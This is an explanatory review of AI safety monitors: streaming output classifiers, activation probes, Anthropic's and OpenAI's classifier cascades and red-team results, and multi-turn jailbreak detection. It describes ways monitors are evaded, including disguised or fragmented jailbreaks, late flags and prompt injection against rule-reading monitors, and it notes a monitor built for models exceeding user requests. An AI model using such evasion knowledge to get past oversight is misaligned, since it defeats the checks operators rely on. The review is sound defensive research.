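The first and last rows show why a score for the whole reply can be misleading. Both monitors have an F1 of 95.9, because F1 counts a flag as correct wherever it appears in the reply. But the version of StreamGuard in the last row was late on about 51 replies, while Qwen3Guard-Stream was late on 18. The two are equally good for labelling stored conversations, but in a live service this version of StreamGuard would let users see more harmful text.

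StreamGuard's main version was on time for 92.6% of the replies, against 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a difference of about 22 replies. Nearly all of that difference arose because StreamGuard missed fewer replies, about 40 instead of 64. Among the replies each monitor flagged, StreamGuard was on time for 97.4% and Qwen3Guard-Stream for 97.6%. On this test, forecasting found more harmful replies but did not flag them sooner relative to the deadline.

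The deadline may be too generous to show such a difference. A flag could count as on time even after the user has read the whole harmful sentence. The measure also counts flags that come too early as on time. The marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the replies, and all 813 replies are unsafe, so a monitor that flagged every reply at once would be on time for all of them. The last column of the table therefore shows the false positive rate. Training on the most harmful continuation produces the most timely flags, but also raises the false positive rate from 4.5% to 6.8%.

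StreamGuard does better than Qwen3Guard-Stream here, but it learned from the scores Qwen3Guard-8B gave its continuations. If that model consistently misjudges some kind of reply, StreamGuard has probably learned the same mistake.

### Letting one label apply where the harm is

Cunningham and colleagues keep the single label for each exchange but change how much each token counts during training. Their activation probe gives token *t* a score *z*ₜ, which the system can convert into a probability. A score of 0 corresponds to 50%, −3 to about 5% and 2 to about 88%.

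They first smooth the scores by averaging each one with the 15 before it:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging the scores of the last 16 tokens prevents one odd token from causing a flag. If 15 tokens score −3 and one scores 8, the average is still about −2.3. Averaging also delays detection. If a reply's scores jump from −3 to 2 when the harm begins, the average does not rise above 0 until the tenth harmful token, which takes 0.2 seconds at 20 ms per token.

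The training procedure then gives each position a weight:

*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ / *τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ / *τ*)

The sum in the denominator covers every position *s* with a full window of 16 tokens, so the weights add up to 1. The temperature *τ* controls how unequal the weights are. A very low temperature puts almost all the weight on the position with the highest score, and a very high one makes the weights nearly equal. Cunningham and colleagues use a temperature of 1. The loss for the exchange is the weighted sum of the cross-entropy losses at each position.

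Suppose an exchange has only three smoothed scores, −3, −3 and 2. Their exponentials are about 0.05, 0.05 and 7.39, which gives these weights and losses:

| Smoothed score | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if the exchange is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.7% | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| −3 | 0.7% | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 98.7% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

If this is the exchange that mocks Tom, the two low scores belong to the harmless opening. With equal weights, the average loss would be 2.07, and training would push those scores up. With weights calculated this way, called softmax weights, the loss is only 0.17, and the opening can keep its low score. The opening of the reply that praises Tom should also have a low score, so training on the two exchanges no longer pushes the opening's score in opposite directions.

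If the exchange is harmless, the score of 2 is a mistake. The weights raise the loss from 0.74 to 2.10, so training focuses on correcting it. This suits a live monitor, since a single confident mistake is enough to stop a reply. Weighting the positions by how far their scores are from zero would not work, because each −3 would get a weight of about 42% and the 2 only about 16%, so training would again raise the scores of the harmless opening.

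In live use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average. After each token, it updates

*e*ₜ = *λz*ₜ + (1 − *λ*)*e*ₜ₋₁

where *λ* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Recent tokens count most, and the system needs to store only one number instead of the last 16 scores. With *λ* = 0.12, an illustrative value, the average in the earlier example would rise above 0 after eight harmful tokens instead of ten. Cunningham and colleagues did not try this average during training, because the simpler one already worked well.

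The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from the model. None of these people had contributed to the training data. With the threshold set so that the probe would refuse only 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one about three times as large, though it flagged more harmless science questions. Smoothing and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best.

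However, neither the training nor the test rewards an early flag. In the example, the loss would be the same wherever the score of 2 appeared. In the test, an attack counts as stopped if the probe flags it at any point, even after most of the harmful answer has appeared. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate how many attacks succeed. The result shows that the probe eventually recognises nearly all of these attacks, but not how much of the answer the attacker would have read before the flag.

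### Following the model's internal states

*TrajGuard* needs no labels for replies. It starts from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions and records the hidden states they produce in the chat model. In each of eight layers, it finds the centre of the harmless states and the centre of the malicious ones, along with how widely each group is spread. While the model writes, the monitor compares each new hidden state with both groups:

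risk = distance from the harmless group − distance from the malicious group

The distances account for each group's spread, so a difference counts for less in directions where the group varies widely. A positive result means the state is closer to the malicious group.

The method relies on a pattern the paper reports in several open models. Just after a model processes a jailbreak, its hidden state often looks like the one a harmless request produces. As the model writes the harmful answer, its states move towards the malicious group. This took more than 37 tokens on average in Llama 2 7B but happened almost immediately in Vicuna 7B. The pattern fits Cunningham and colleagues' finding that some disguised requests become detectable only after the reply begins.

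The monitor leaves out extreme risk values and takes an average over eight tokens. It then averages across the layers and applies a running average. If the result stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, the service pauses the reply and asks a language model whether the prompt and the partial reply are harmful. In the main tests, the chat model acted as this judge. If the judge classifies the text as safe, the monitor resets its running average so the same passage does not trigger it again.

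The tests used 12 kinds of jailbreak and four open models, all much older than current ones. *TrajGuard* reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from between 52% and 75%, depending on the model, to between 2% and 10%. The paper also reports that, on most of the models, fewer attacks succeeded with *TrajGuard* than with Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard. However, these two guard models checked only the prompts, so the comparison favours a monitor that checks the reply.

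On average, the monitor intervened after 18 to 33 tokens for most kinds of attack and after about 86 for the kind that took longest. At 20 ms per token, that is 0.4 to 1.7 seconds of text. These counts start at the beginning of the reply, not where the harm begins, so they do not show how many interventions were on time.

In a test on Vicuna 7B, adding the judge cut the share of harmless requests that the monitor wrongly stopped from 18.4% to 1.0%, not counting those the model already refused. It raised the checking time per reply from 0.8 ms to 190 ms, still much less than the 750 ms needed to run the judge every 40 tokens without the monitor. The paper also gives an average checking time of 5.2 ms per token. That would come to 666 ms for a reply of 128 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the totals above.

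The judge has the same problem as any other monitor, because it has to read an unfinished reply, but it does so less often. The system called the judge only 0.06 times per request on 200 general instructions, but 0.47 times per request on harmless requests with alarming wording. Teachers, nurses and security workers would therefore see more pauses than most users. Real traffic may also cause more alarms than these curated prompts did, as Tehabsim and colleagues found with other detectors that use internal values.

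### Are fine-grained labels worth their cost?

Each method asks its builders for something different:

| Method | What the builders need besides a label for each exchange | Needs the chat model's internal values? |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | A model's label for each sentence, and each word's part of speech | No |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Continuations from each token of unsafe replies, and a second model's verdict on the partial text | No |
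| StreamGuard | Continuations from selected points in replies to unsafe prompts, and a score for each | No |
| Probe with weighted training | Nothing | Yes |
| *TrajGuard* | Labelled instructions instead of exchanges, and a judge during live use | Yes |

Generating continuations can take a lot of computation. Continuing a 600-token reply 16 times from every token, with each version also ending at 600 tokens, would require about 2.9 million generated tokens. Starting from every eighth token would reduce this to about 360,000. Kavumba and colleagues found that a version of StreamGuard with targets at roughly every eighth position performed almost the same as the main version. It flagged 93.1% of the unsafe replies on time and 4.6% of the harmless ones.

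StreamGuard's targets are also easier to reuse than labels tied to token positions, because they belong to stretches of text, and different families of models divide text into tokens differently. Kavumba and colleagues reused them to train a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which was on time for 92.3% of the replies and missed 3.5%.

Labels that take more work to produce are not necessarily more reliable. The boundaries in Qwen3Guard-Stream's training data and the targets in StreamGuard's both depend on Qwen3Guard's verdicts. The Streaming Content Monitor's labels depend on another model's verdict on each sentence and on a rule about grammar. All three sets of labels look precise because they apply to exact positions, but a mistake by the judging model would still make them wrong.

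A company with access to its model's internal values and many labelled exchanges therefore has good reason to start with weighted training. This method avoids these extra sources of error, and Cunningham and colleagues tested it at a much lower false positive rate on ordinary conversations than the other methods reached on their harmless test sets. Someone monitoring another company's model cannot use a probe. Of the methods they can use, forecasting has the best evidence, though its advantage over boundary labels is small and comes from a single test of timing.

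Testing is different because nobody can tell whether a flag was timely or late without knowing where the harm begins. Having people label individual sentences is practical at this scale, as the 813 replies show. An operator could have people mark the first harmful sentence in a few hundred replies from its own service, then record how much of each reply a user would have seen before the monitor stopped it. A much larger sample of ordinary replies would give the false positive rate at the same threshold.

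## How can every exchange be checked at an acceptable cost?

A live monitor has to examine every exchange, although nearly all of them are harmless. An operator that runs a strong guard model on all its traffic therefore pays mostly to check ordinary exchanges about homework, recipes and computer code. A smaller guard model would cost less, but Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally catch more attacks at the same false positive rate. Anthropic and OpenAI now both run a cheap check on every exchange and a thorough check on only a small fraction of them.

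### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues described a system with two guard models. One read the user's input, and the other read the reply while the chat model was writing it. The researchers trained both on examples that a language model had generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content in ordinary language. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.

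Anthropic built two versions. The first was a prototype whose guard models came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they protected. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours and submitted 113 reports, but no report showed the model answering all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so it was far too strict to use.

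The second version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and covered only chemical weapons. Its guard models added 23.7% to the cost of running the chat model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which is about 19 more refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the prototype's broader rules, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

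The paid attackers tested only the prototype, so the evidence that the second version resists jailbreaks comes from automated tests. Anthropic's later summary, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, mentions that someone found one universal jailbreak against this generation in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting weaknesses.

### Reading both sides of the exchange

When two guard models each check half of an exchange, both can miss something obvious from the whole. Suppose a pupil tells the homework assistant to call Tom "the old kettle", then asks for a rhyme about how badly the kettle smells. The reply alone looks like a silly rhyme about a kettle, so a guard model also needs the pupil's message to detect that it is about Tom. An attacker can also scatter a request through harmless text, so that it becomes recognisable only when the chat model puts it together.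 Cunningham and colleagues found that both kinds of disguise could get past Anthropic's earlier system.

Such disguises also make the chat model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. It answered 49% correctly with one disguise and 32.3% with another. Cunningham and colleagues were worried by this gap because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

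An exchange classifier, a single guard model that reads the reply together with the input, replaced the two guard models. It needed no new training method, because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. But it took 50% more compute to run, because the larger of the two old guard models also had to read the replies.

They then built two cheaper systems. The table compares all four, with computing cost relative to the old pair of guard models. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

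| System | Relative cost | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two guard models | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a guard model | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

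The last system costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, mostly because it checks fewer exchanges with the expensive model.

### The cost of a cascade

Kramár and colleagues trace cascades to a 2001 system for finding objects in images. Its first step used little computation and rejected most of the candidates, leaving the doubtful ones for closer examination.

Suppose a service handles *N* exchanges. The first stage checks all of them at a cost of *c*₁ each, and passes a share *e* to the second stage, which costs *c*₂ per exchange. The total is *Nc*₁ + *eNc*₂, so the average is

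cost per exchange = *c*₁ + *ec*₂

Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade of two guard models. The first used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units. The first model accounts for 77% of this, which matches the share they report.

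The same formula shows how much different changes would save:

| Design | First-stage cost | Share escalated | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-stage model on everything | None | 100% | 1.000 |
| Smaller guard model first | 0.333 | 10% | 0.433 |
| Smaller guard model first, half as many escalated | 0.333 | 5% | 0.383 |
| Probe first | Almost 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |

Halving the number of escalated exchanges would have reduced the cascade's cost by only 12%. Even if the first stage had escalated nothing, the cost would have been a third of a unit. A much larger saving required a first stage that cost much less. Replacing the smaller guard model with a probe reduces the cascade's cost from 0.433 to 0.055 units, a factor of 7.9. Cunningham and colleagues report a roughly eightfold reduction.

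The formula fits the earlier step less well. The cascade of two guard models reportedly cut the cost of the original exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. An updated second-stage model would have cut the cost to a third by itself, and according to the formula, the cascade should have cut it by another factor of 2.3, for a combined reduction of about 6.9 times. The published inputs are rounded, which may explain part of the gap. The formula also assumes that every exchange costs the same to check, but escalated ones may be longer than average.

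The cost of a cascade with an almost free first stage is more sensitive to changes in traffic. If a news story about a poisoning doubled the share of escalated exchanges from 5.5% to 11%, the cost of checking would double. The same increase of 5.5 percentage points would raise the older cascade's cost by only 13%. An operator therefore needs spare capacity for the second stage, or escalated exchanges will wait in a queue.

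### Why a probe is almost free

A probe does only one multiplication and one addition for each of the chat model's internal values. Cunningham and colleagues give an example based on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, for which they assume 46 layers with 4,096 values each. A probe that reads every layer then needs

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate guard model has to process the text from scratch, which takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A small guard model with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many as the probe. By the same rule, the chat model itself needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of a percent to the computation.

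This calculation leaves out the work of building the probe. A probe works only with the model it was trained on, so the developer has to train a new one for each chat model. Training takes little compute, and Cunningham and colleagues could test several versions at the same time. They found it faster to recalculate the model's internal values during training than to store them, because moving so much data took longer than producing it again.

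### Combining the two verdicts

The first stage of a cascade can tolerate many false alarms. If the probe wrongly flags a chemistry student's question, the question gets a second check instead of a refusal. But the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage escalates, so it can't catch attempts that the first stage misses. If the first stage escalates 98% of attempts and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold of their earlier cascade low enough to escalate the vast majority of known attacks.

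In the final system, the probe also has a say in the second stage. The system combines its score with the score from a guard model based on Claude Haiku 4.5:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard model score

These scores use the earlier scale, where 0 means a probability of 50%. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 (about 88%) and the guard model gives it −3 (about 5%). The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%. If the threshold were 0, the exchange would continue.

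Averaging two detectors' scores helps most when the detectors make different mistakes. On stored attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the guard model's than two guard models' scores did with each other. The probe and guard model together also stopped more attacks than two guard models together, even though two guard models need more computation. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison using the test attacks, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights worked almost as well.

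On the same stored data, a cascade of this kind stopped more attacks than the guard model alone, at about a hundredth of the cost. Almost all of the cascade's cost comes from the second stage, so the probe must have escalated about 1% of the exchanges. On live traffic, the final system escalated 5.5%, so it costs about one-eighteenth as much as running the guard model on every exchange.

### A month of live traffic

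Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recording what the system would have refused. It flagged one in 2,000 queries. Only about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges ended in a flag.

At the service with 10 million exchanges a day, the probe would escalate 550,000 and the system would flag 5,000. If 1,000 of the day's exchanges were jailbreak attempts, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct, even if the system caught every attempt. That is much better than the 1% in the earlier example, but the system would still refuse at least 4,000 harmless exchanges a day.

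The previous cascade refused a slightly smaller share of traffic, 0.036%, which would be 3,600 exchanges a day. The new system therefore uses less compute but is no more lenient towards harmless users. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one comes from the first week after deployment and the systems protected different chat models.

Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries, about 32% less than the 0.073% that the old pair of guard models refused in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison. Anthropic reports a reduction of 87% because it compares the 0.05% with an older figure of 0.38%. That older figure measured the increase in refusals across a sample of conversations, each of which may contain several queries. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but it is a flag rate, so it includes any real attempts in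 the traffic.

The saving in computing cost is much larger. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The same guard model would add a larger percentage to the cost of a smaller chat model, which would cost less to run.

### What the attackers found

Anthropic also paid people to attack the final system. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

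One vulnerability is too few to establish that this system is safer than the others. If it had the same vulnerability rate as the old pair, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. If it had the same rate as the previous cascade, they would produce one or none about half the time.

Grouping the systems gives somewhat better evidence. The three systems that read both sides of the exchange had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, while the old pair had 13 in 695,000. That is a drop of more than half in the rate, and chance is a less likely explanation for it. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test conditions for the two cascades. They replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave the attackers sample questions with the criteria for grading answers. The extra help and money should have made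 the cascades easier to break, so they probably don't explain the lower rate.

The bounty programme missed attacks. In their ICLR conference abstract, Cunningham and colleagues call the cascade of two guard models production-grade and report that no attack on it drew detailed answers to all eight questions. A footnote in the longer paper adds that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The newer system faced only about a third as many queries in its own programme, so its clean record is weaker evidence than it may seem.

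All the figures come from Anthropic, which built the systems, recruited the attackers and graded the answers. The company also had several outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, attack versions of the system. An independent test of the final system, with published results, would be more convincing than another round of the company's own programme.

### OpenAI's topic classifiers and safety reasoner

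OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a cascade whose first stage checks whether a conversation is about either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Several classifiers do this, some using the chat model's internal values, and a flag from any of them sends the content to the second stage. There, a language model trained to reason about safety rules decides which risk category the reply belongs to, if any, and blocks high-risk replies.

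Cunningham and colleagues point out that their first stage looks for jailbreak attempts, whereas OpenAI's looks for topics. If a biology teacher asks how viruses spread, OpenAI's first stage should escalate the question and Anthropic's should not. A topic is easier to recognise than a harmful purpose, so a simple classifier can be enough. But the share of exchanges it escalates depends on what people use the service for. Suppose the second stage uses half as much computation per exchange as the chat model. If 4% of a general service's traffic concerns the two topics, the second stage adds 2% to the chat model's computation. On a programming service where 30% of the traffic touches on security, it adds 15%.

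A disguise that hides the topic could also get past a topic classifier. In the kettle example, a classifier for bullying might miss the topic because the text appears to be about kitchenware. Classifiers that use the chat model's internal values may do better, since the model has to work out what the user means to answer them.

OpenAI added another safeguard with GPT-5.6 and kept it for Astra. For higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's internal values for signs that it is about to write something harmful. If they find any, the service stops showing new text while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The reply then continues or ends. *TrajGuard* uses a similar pause, and in both designs a false alarm briefly delays a harmless user's answer instead of ending it. OpenAI trains and adjusts its classifiers separately for each model.

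The second stage is slow and uses a lot of computing because the monitor has to write out its reasoning before it reaches a verdict. At 20 ms per token, 300 tokens of reasoning would take 6 seconds. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that in some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing. That would add 19% to the computing used for everything else, not far below the 23.7% added by the first Constitutional Classifiers. OpenAI's figure may include other products, since the company also uses the reasoning monitor for images and video. The company often starts a launch with strict rules and a lot of computing, then adjusts the rules as it learns more about the risks.

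Checking the model's own actions adds to the cost. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, looking for signs that it is going beyond what the user asked. The monitor is meant to catch misbehaviour by the model, not jailbreak attempts, but it also needs computing power, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the cost "significant". Because the monitor runs while the model works, a harmful action can happen before it intervenes.

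Stricter monitoring also inconveniences users. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It acknowledges that the safeguards also hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested how Astra and its safeguards together handle biology requests. The combined system refused 82.9% of the requests that should be refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. The test does not show how much of either change came from the monitor, because the chat model had also become better at refusing.

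OpenAI had four private companies look for jailbreaks in Astra and its safeguards. When the system blocked an attempt, OpenAI told them at which stage, which an ordinary user would not know. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploiting software flaws, and the company says it has taken measures against them. One part of this automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours, counting only the model under attack. Testing a monitor thoroughly is therefore expensive, but the expense doesn't grow with every exchange.

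### gpt-oss-safeguard, a monitor that reads the rules

OpenAI's second-stage monitor resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model the company released in October 2025. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard and run it on their own computers. It takes a written policy and a piece of text and returns a verdict and its reasoning. The school could give it the rule against mocking real people and add a paragraph about when a joke is acceptable.

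OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests two sizes, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. It compares them with the general models they came from, with GPT-5 and with Safety Reasoner, the version that OpenAI uses internally. The last column shows how often a model classified a text correctly under every one of several policies at once:

| Model | F1 on ToxicChat | All policies correct |
|---|---|---|
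| gpt-oss-20b | 75.9% | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.9% | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.7% | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 81.0% | 43.2% |
| Safety Reasoner | 81.3% | 52.2% |

Training the models to apply policies helped more than making them larger. On ToxicChat, the smaller safeguard model did slightly better than the larger one. The figures in the last column are low partly because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A model that got each of ten policies right 93% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only about 48% of the time.

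The ToxicChat scores are a poor measure of how well a detector catches jailbreaks. About 7.1% of the messages in that dataset are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreak attempts. If all the attempts also count as toxic, they make up about a quarter of the toxic messages. A detector that missed every jailbreak but made no other mistakes would then still reach an F1 of about 86%. An operator would need to measure jailbreak detection separately, as Lin and colleagues did.

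According to OpenAI, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly for complex risks. OpenAI also says that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and compute-intensive to run easily on everything. To deal with this, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner checks, and sometimes lets the conversation continue during the check, so the verdict may come late.

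A monitor that follows written instructions may also follow an attacker's instructions, because the attacker writes the text it has to judge. In one test, OpenAI checked whether a user's message could make its safeguard models say a phrase that their instructions prohibited. The larger model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, each less often than the general model it came from. The models were acting as chatbots, which is not their intended use, so the rates may differ when they classify text. A company that plans to use such a model as its second stage should repeat the test in that role, with the attack placed inside the exchange the model judges.

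## How can a monitor catch an attempt spread over many messages?

A user can divide a jailbreak attempt among several messages, none of which breaks a rule by itself. Suppose a pupil gets a mocking rhyme about Tom from the homework assistant in four steps:

| Message | Judged alone | Judged with the conversation so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write a cheerful rhyme about a boy who sits by the window | Harmless | Harmless |
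| 2. Make him clumsy, like a cartoon character | Harmless | Harmless |
| 3. Say that he always smells of cheese | Harmless | Harmless, as far as anyone can tell |
| 4. Call him Tom and mention our class | Harmless | Turns the rhyme into mockery of a real pupil |

A monitor that reads only the fourth message sees a request to put a name in a rhyme. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this problem formally. Let *g* be the risk score of a turn (one exchange within a conversation) judged alone, and *G* its score judged with the earlier turns. A harmful conversation belongs to this class if

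max *g* < *τ* and max *G* ≥ *θ*

where *τ* and *θ* are the thresholds for the two scores. A monitor that judges turns alone misses all these conversations by definition. Lowering *τ* would catch some of them, but it would also flag pupils who only want a name in a rhyme.

### Which turn should the label mark?

An annotator would be right to label the whole conversation harmful, but that label doesn't show when a monitor should act. Another pupil might send the same first three messages while writing a cartoon, so a monitor that stopped the conversation at the second message would stop both pupils. The best time to act is after the fourth message arrives and before the assistant answers it. A monitor that acts at that point scores no better against the conversation label than one that waits until the assistant has written the rhyme.

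Labels for single turns can mark different points in an attempt. The pupil's plan may begin with the first message, a careful reader could recognise it at the fourth, and the harm appears in the reply. In a longer conversation, these points can be many turns apart.

Human raters labelled every turn of 2,177 dialogues for *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), but they knew the attacker's aim from the start. They might therefore mark "make him clumsy" as part of the attack, which a live monitor could not yet know. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik copy the conversation's label to every turn and give later turns more weight in training, so the last turn of a four-turn conversation counts four times as much as the first. Training still pushes the model to flag harmless openings, but less strongly than it would with equal weights.

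*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used three classifiers to label each reply, and defined the first harmful turn as the first one where at least two of them labelled the reply harmful. By this definition, its detector flagged one set of conversations an average of 1.11 turns before the first harmful turn. When one classifier's label was enough, the same detector was 1.53 turns late. That difference is large for conversations averaging about five turns, so whether the detector counts as early or late depends largely on the definition.

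The classifiers also received each reply without the conversation around it. They could recognise the finished rhyme about Tom, but they might have classed every reply as harmless if the pupil had asked for one line at a time.

Choosing which turn to label harmful is even harder with agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) labels a step harmful only if it directly carries out an attack, but warns that earlier steps also carry risk. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that an agent may do something harmful, such as gaining access to login details, several requests before the one that completes the plan. In that case, marking only the completing request as harmful would set the monitor's deadline too late.

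### Rereading the whole conversation

The most direct solution is to give a guard model the full conversation at every turn. If each turn adds *m* tokens, the guard model reads *m* tokens at the first turn, 2*m* at the second, and so on. Over *T* turns, the total is

*m* + 2*m* + … + *Tm* = *mT*(*T* + 1) / 2

If a monitor rereads the whole conversation after every turn, doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the number of tokens it reads. A model that reads from left to right also compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of *n* tokens requires about *n*²/2 comparisons in each layer. Rereading a conversation of *T* turns, each *m* tokens long, therefore requires about *m*²*T*³/6 comparisons per layer, which grows with the cube of the number of turns.

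Caching avoids most of this work. The internal values for the earlier tokens don't change when new ones arrive, so the service can store them and process only the new turn. The guard model then processes *mT* tokens in total and makes about *m*²*T*²/2 comparisons per layer. With 256 tokens per turn, the totals are:

| Turns | Tokens processed, rereading | Tokens processed, caching | Comparisons per layer, rereading | Comparisons per layer, caching |
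|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9,216 | 2,048 | 7 million | 2 million |
| 24 | 76,800 | 6,144 | 161 million | 19 million |
| 100 | 1,292,800 | 25,600 | 11 billion | 328 million |

At 24 turns, caching cuts the number of tokens processed by a factor of 12.5 and the number of comparisons by a factor of 8.5. But the stored values take up more memory with every turn, and the service has to keep them until the user's next message or recompute them. Caching also doesn't work for models in which earlier tokens can attend to later ones, because each new message changes all the values.

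*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector on each user message in a set of conversations, first alone and then together with the user's earlier messages. The published rates imply 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations. Including the earlier messages reduced both kinds of error. The detector wrongly flagged 18 of the harmless conversations instead of 42, and missed 6 of the harmful ones instead of 9.

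Giving a monitor more of the conversation doesn't always help, though. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on the whole conversation and on only the last five turns. None did better with the whole conversation, and Llama Guard 4's F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.51 when it was given only the last five turns. The researchers suspect that the harmless text dilutes the evidence. A five-turn window also limits how much text the monitor has to process, but an attacker can defeat it by spreading the attempt over more than five turns.

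An activation probe gets the history almost free, but Google DeepMind's selected probe for Gemini still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks.

### Keeping a running state

Instead of rereading, a monitor can keep a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises the conversation and update it after each message. Albrethsen and colleagues, who work at the security company Highflame, built DeepContext this way. A small language model converts the latest message into numbers, and a recurrent network combines them with the stored state:

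*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ *c*ₜ

Here *h*ₜ is the new state, *h*ₜ₋₁ the old one and *c*ₜ a candidate calculated from the old state and the new message. The network calculates a value of *z*ₜ between 0 and 1 for each number in the state. If *z*ₜ is 0.1, the new value is 90% old state and 10% candidate. The final classifier uses both the state and the latest message, so it can also catch an attempt made in a single message.

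Each update took an average of 19 ms, and this time doesn't grow with the conversation. But the state could lose a detail before it matters. When the pupil asks to call the boy Tom, the state must still record that the rhyme ridicules him.

In a test on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations, DeepContext caught 83% of the jailbreaks. 86% of its flags were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the harmless conversations. Of the other nine systems, the one with the highest F1 score caught 60% of the jailbreaks. DeepContext's training data included different examples from some of the collections used in the test, which probably helped it. The speed comparison is uncertain because the paper lists one competitor's time per turn as 125 ms in one place and 1,430 ms in another.

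DeepContext raised its first flag after an average of 4.24 turns. Those turns are counted from the start of the conversation, so the average doesn't show whether the flag came before the harm. *TrajGuard*'s token counts have the same limitation.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik also use a small recurrent network, which takes 0.2 ms to process an eight-turn conversation. But at each turn, their software recalculates the network's inputs from the whole conversation, which took 73 ms per turn at 8 turns, 407 ms at 32 and 1,743 ms at 128. Keeping a running state between turns saves little time unless the service also updates the inputs incrementally.

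The same paper reports a flaw in CoSafe, a dataset of multi-turn conversations. In the version it examined, every conversation labelled as gradually escalating has three user messages and every other conversation has one, so a program that only counts messages classifies them all correctly. To avoid this shortcut, the paper uses synthetic conversations generated with eight user messages each. However, a general language model that read the full text classified the original test set of these conversations perfectly, so good results on such easy examples are little evidence of how well a monitor would work on live traffic.

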